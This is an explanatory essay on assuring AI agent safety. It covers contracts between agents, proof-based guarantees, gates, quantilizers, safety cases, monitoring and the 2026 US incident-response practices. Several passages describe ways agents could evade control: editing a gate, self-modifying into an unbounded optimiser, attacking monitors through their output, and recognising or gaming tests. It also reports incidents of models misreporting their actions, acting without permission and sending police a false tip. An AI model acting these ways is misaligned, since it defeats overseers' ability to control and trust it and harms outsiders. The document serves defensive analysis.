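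| Agent | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Backup agent | At least 60 GB free at midnight | It never fills the disk, and leaves at least 60 GB free at 6 a.m. |
| Report agent | At least 60 GB free at 6 a.m. | It never fills the disk, and leaves at least 60 GB free at midnight |

An evaluator can check each contract separately. If 60 gigabytes are free on the first midnight, the backup agent leaves enough space for the report agent at 6 a.m., the report agent leaves enough for the backup agent at the next midnight, and so on. The disk therefore never fills up, even though nobody has tested the agents together.

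The contracts can also include failure rates. If each agent breaks its promise on at most one shift in a thousand when its assumption holds, the chance of any breach in 30 days is at most 60 × 0.1%, or 6%. This limit holds even if the failures are not independent.

Each agent relies on the other, so the argument is circular, but this is harmless here because each relies only on a promise the other has already kept. Circular reasoning can fail when the promises are to do something eventually. Suppose each agent promises to unlock its file at some point, provided the other unlocks its own. Both files could stay locked forever without either agent breaking its contract, much as the server that kept postponing its security update never installed it.

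Contracts also have to cover every way the agents can affect each other. The two agents that could leak a customer's address through a shared notes folder could both keep a contract about disk space and still leak the address. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) makes a similar point about permissions. It defines a delegation envelope as the set of actions an agent may take without asking, given the meaning of the request, the evidence the agent may use, the method it may follow and the authority it has. In the paper's example, an agent may hold a new fare for a domestic trip if the cabin is the same and the price rises by no more than $200.

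Armesto and Kolb show that checking each action against the envelope is not enough. A company might let the same person draft and approve payments, but forbid anyone to do both for one payment. The rules for the agent therefore have to cover sequences of actions. Their framework is conceptual, and they have not yet tested whether it improves results.

In an open environment, an assumption may turn out to be false. A short program can check the disk at midnight and keep the backup agent from starting if less than 60 gigabytes are free. Whether a group of sellers has secretly agreed on prices is much harder for a program to check, so a contract that assumes honest competition may fail without anyone noticing.

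### Proofs relative to a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious kind of conditional guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The proof may establish an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

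Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to $\varepsilon$ if the world model is adequate, and the chance that the model is inadequate is $\delta$. Then

$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million and $\delta$ at 1%, the limit is just over 1%. A better proof would hardly lower it, just as more test runs hardly helped when a test missed 1% of situations.

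Critics doubt that anyone can make $\delta$ small for the harms that matter most. To prove that an agent will never help a fraudster, a developer needs a definition of fraud and a model of what people will do with the agent's emails. Even for a physical machine, the model has to describe wear, damage and sabotage well enough for the proof to apply.

Supporters can reply that the world model can leave most of the world undetermined and include only limits on what can happen, like the partial hypotheses of infra-Bayesianism. AI systems could also help write the models and proofs, while people check them with much simpler software. This reply is persuasive for a system that affects the world through a few well-understood channels, such as a controller for a pump. It is much weaker for an agent that talks to people, because nobody has a mathematical model of what a conversation may lead people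 to do.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem (1953) does not rule out such proofs, though some people reject them because they believe it shows that no program can verify another program's behaviour. The theorem applies to any property that depends only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written, and that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no program can correctly determine whether *every* possible program has it or lacks it.

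No checking program can always tell whether another program will ever output a command to delete a database. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any program $p$ stops. We would write a new program that runs $p$, discards its output, and outputs the delete command if $p$ stops, and then check whether the new program ever outputs that command. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every $p$, whether $p$ stops.

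The theorem leaves several possibilities open:

- A developer can prove a property of one particular program.
- A checker can approve only programs it has proved safe and answer "don't know" for the rest.
- A regulator can require developers to write programs in a restricted form that a checker can always handle.
- A checker can in principle examine every state of a program with a fixed amount of memory, although this may take far too long.

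The company can also avoid verifying the language model by sending all of its server agent's commands through a gate, such as a 20-line program that rejects deletions outside one folder. A proof about the gate covers every command that passes through it, whatever the model does. But the proof assumes that the agent has no other route to the disk and can't edit the gate. It also covers only deletions, so the agent could still do the same damage by overwriting a file with blanks.

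### Limiting how hard an agent searches

A gate blocks only the actions that someone thought to forbid. A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction $f$ of a trusted range of ordinary actions, offers some protection against bad actions that nobody has identified.

Let $\gamma(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in the trusted range, and let $e(a)$ be the error in its estimated value. The average size of the error over the trusted range is $c$. Because the quantilizer picks from a fraction $f$ of that range, it makes no action more than $1/f$ times as likely as before. If $q(a)$ is the probability that it picks $a$, then

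$$\sum_a q(a)\,|e(a)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{f}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,|e(a)| \;=\; \frac{c}{f}$$

If the average error is 0.001 and the system picks at random from the top 1% of actions, the expected error is at most 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. This bound holds even if the designers don't know which actions have large errors.

The choice of $f$ is a compromise between safety and performance. In the next table, one ordinary plan in 10,000 contains a loophole that makes it look better than all the others.

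| Fraction $f$ | Largest expected error if $c$ = 0.001 | Chance of picking the loophole |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (copies ordinary behaviour) | 0.001 | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10% |

An agent that always picks the best-looking plan would pick the loophole every time. If values run from 0 to 1, no error can be larger than 1, so the bound in the last row adds no information.

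These figures apply to a single choice. If a quantilizer that uses the top 1% makes 100 independent choices of this kind, it has a 63% chance of picking a loophole at least once. Designers can reduce the number of choices by having the agent pick whole plans instead of single steps, but then they need a trusted range of plans. Other agents can also make $c$ larger. If sellers learn how a purchasing agent ranks offers, they can fill the market with offers that look better than they are, so ordinary choices are no longer safe.

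A quantilizer that can modify itself could also create a successor with no limit on its search. Suppose one in 1,000 of the ordinary actions in a software team's records replaces a selection rule with one that always takes the best-looking option. If the agent estimates that this change is valuable enough to be in the top 1% of actions, it would make the change with probability 0.001/0.01, or 10%.

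The bound still holds, but it may no longer be useful. If the agent overestimates the value of this change by 100, the change alone adds 0.1 to $c$, so the bound is at least 10. Designers who measured $c$ only on actions that did not change the rule would have calculated a much lower bound. They could remove self-modifying actions from the trusted range, but they would first have to recognise them, and the server agent changed itself with an ordinary delete command.

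### Keeping the evidence up to date

Evidence about an agent starts to go out of date as soon as the developer releases the agent, so the owner has to keep collecting evidence and revising the safety case. Developers have also begun to apply the idea of a safety case well before release.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

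According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines address several ways in which a model can corrupt its own test:

- Developers should clean up their training tasks and penalise models that exploit a test environment.
- They should track how often models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which to block further progress.
- Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide it.
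- Agents' transcripts should go into storage that nobody can rewrite.
- A live monitor should alert a person on call and pause the run before it causes harm.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post, describes a wider process in which a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before it moves from there to the public. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of their isolation. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that later that month OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on capability, the first of which would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model.

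OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that internal reviews can stop a product. According to press reports recounted by thezvi, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to act without permission. But the public sees only the faults a review catches. Thezvi thinks the training proposal would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out, but doubts whether it would be enough.

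A staged release adds evidence from real use. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that agencies in five countries advise organisations to deploy agents incrementally and keep reassessing them. Suppose a company with 10,000 tasks a day gives a new agent a random 1% of them for 30 days. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, the company can expect about 15 failures in those 3,000 tasks, compared with 1,500 if it had given the agent every task. If it sees no failures, the 3/n bound of 0.1% applies to the real mix of tasks, including kinds nobody thought to test.

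This works only if the company notices the failures. Sellers may also not react to a small release, since they have little reason to study an agent that accounts for 1% of their orders. The bound could therefore hold for the trial but not for the full release.

When harmful actions are rare, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions but also flags 1% of harmless ones. If the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, the monitor will raise about 100 false alarms a day and catch about one harmful action. If every alarm pauses the agent, it will hardly get any work done. If people review the alarms while the agent keeps running, it may finish the harmful action before anyone looks.

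### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute (NIST), signals-intelligence agency (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published the first government guidance on what to do when this happens. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It calls these systems "super intelligence", the current US administration's term for AI.

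The document defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on their task, or the measures that keep people in control. A near-miss is an event that had a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. For example, it is probably a control incident if a purchasing agent places a large order without permission to finish its task, but not if it places the order because a seller hid instructions in a listing.

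Several of the practices assume that an agent shares an environment with its own controls. NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their security, to limit communication between agents to intended channels, and to use computing infrastructure only once where possible. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the rest. Agents should have no access to the logs or monitors, and operators should assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor that reads it. After an incident, people should verify the key facts and models from a different family should cross-check them, to reduce the risk that the investigators share the agent's blind spots.

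The operator should restart the system only after rebuilding it from verified copies and checking that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. If the incident happened during training, the recovery must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. A replay is a closed test, so it can show that the operator has fixed this fault but not that a capable agent has no similar route.

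Near-misses could provide evidence long before enough serious incidents have occurred to measure their rate. Suppose that one near-miss in 50 becomes an incident, and a company records 20 near-misses and no incidents in 10,000 tasks. It can then estimate about 0.4 incidents per 10,000 tasks, or 0.004%, whereas the absence of incidents alone gives only an upper bound of 0.03%. The estimate depends on the 50-to-one ratio, which an industry can learn only by pooling reports.

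Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* notes that no comprehensive registry yet exists for control failures that developers find in private evaluations. The op-ed proposes a short common record of the agent's task, the limit it crossed, how people detected and contained the failure, and what happened to outsiders. Under the US practices, sharing such details with the government is voluntary unless another law requires it. The practices may still gain legal force, because the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably.

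Outsiders are in the weakest position. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts about 30 incidents that four AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and says that about half reached an outside party. One model sent police in Philadelphia a false tip that went undetected for 72 days. He objects that the NIST practices are written for developers, exclude attacks through hidden instructions, and leave out the accounts and access tokens that agents use to act on other people's systems. His company works in this field, so he has an interest in the answer, but such delays support his advice that organisations keep their own logs of what visiting agents do.

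The agencies present the practices as a first version. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces further work on how responsibilities are divided among developers, deployers and users. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, workshop participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. In March, NIST (2026) had already found gaps in monitoring after release and repeated calls for more guidance on it.

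### Which test assumptions each approach relaxes

The bound from a closed test needed five assumptions. Each approach relaxes some of them and leaves others in place:

| Assumption | Open-world evaluation | Conditional guarantee | Quantilizer | Continuing assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix of situations | Relaxed, for the few situations it samples | Replaced by stated limits | Needed to estimate $c$ | Relaxed, because evidence comes from real use |
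| Independent trials | Seldom relevant with so few runs | Not needed for a proof | Not needed for the bound on one choice | Needed for a failure rate |
| System does not change | Needed once the run is over | Needed for the parts that the proof covers | Needed | Relaxed, if the owner reviews each change |
| Environment does not react | Relaxed on a small scale | Relaxed within the stated limits | Needed to keep $c$ low | Relaxed, after a delay |
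| System cannot affect the scorer | Partly relaxed, because people read the logs | Needed for the gate and its sensors | Partly relaxed, because the bound allows for rare errors | Needed for logs and monitors |

The approaches have different gaps, so an owner can combine them. A staged release can test whether the assumptions in a contract hold, and a gate can limit the damage while the owner waits for evidence from real use. A plan for approving changes in advance can specify which updates send the agent back to an earlier stage.

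No combination of methods removes the need for something the agent can't alter, such as a gate, a log or a person's judgement. A certificate is therefore strongest when someone else's system enforces the property. If a bank refuses any payment that would take a purchasing agent's spending over $5,000 a month, and the agent has no other way to pay, the limit holds even if the agent rewrites its own instructions or sellers have studied it for a year. A bank can't enforce a promise that the agent will get a fair price, so the owner has to rely on contracts with assumptions it can't fully check and on evidence from a market that keeps changing.
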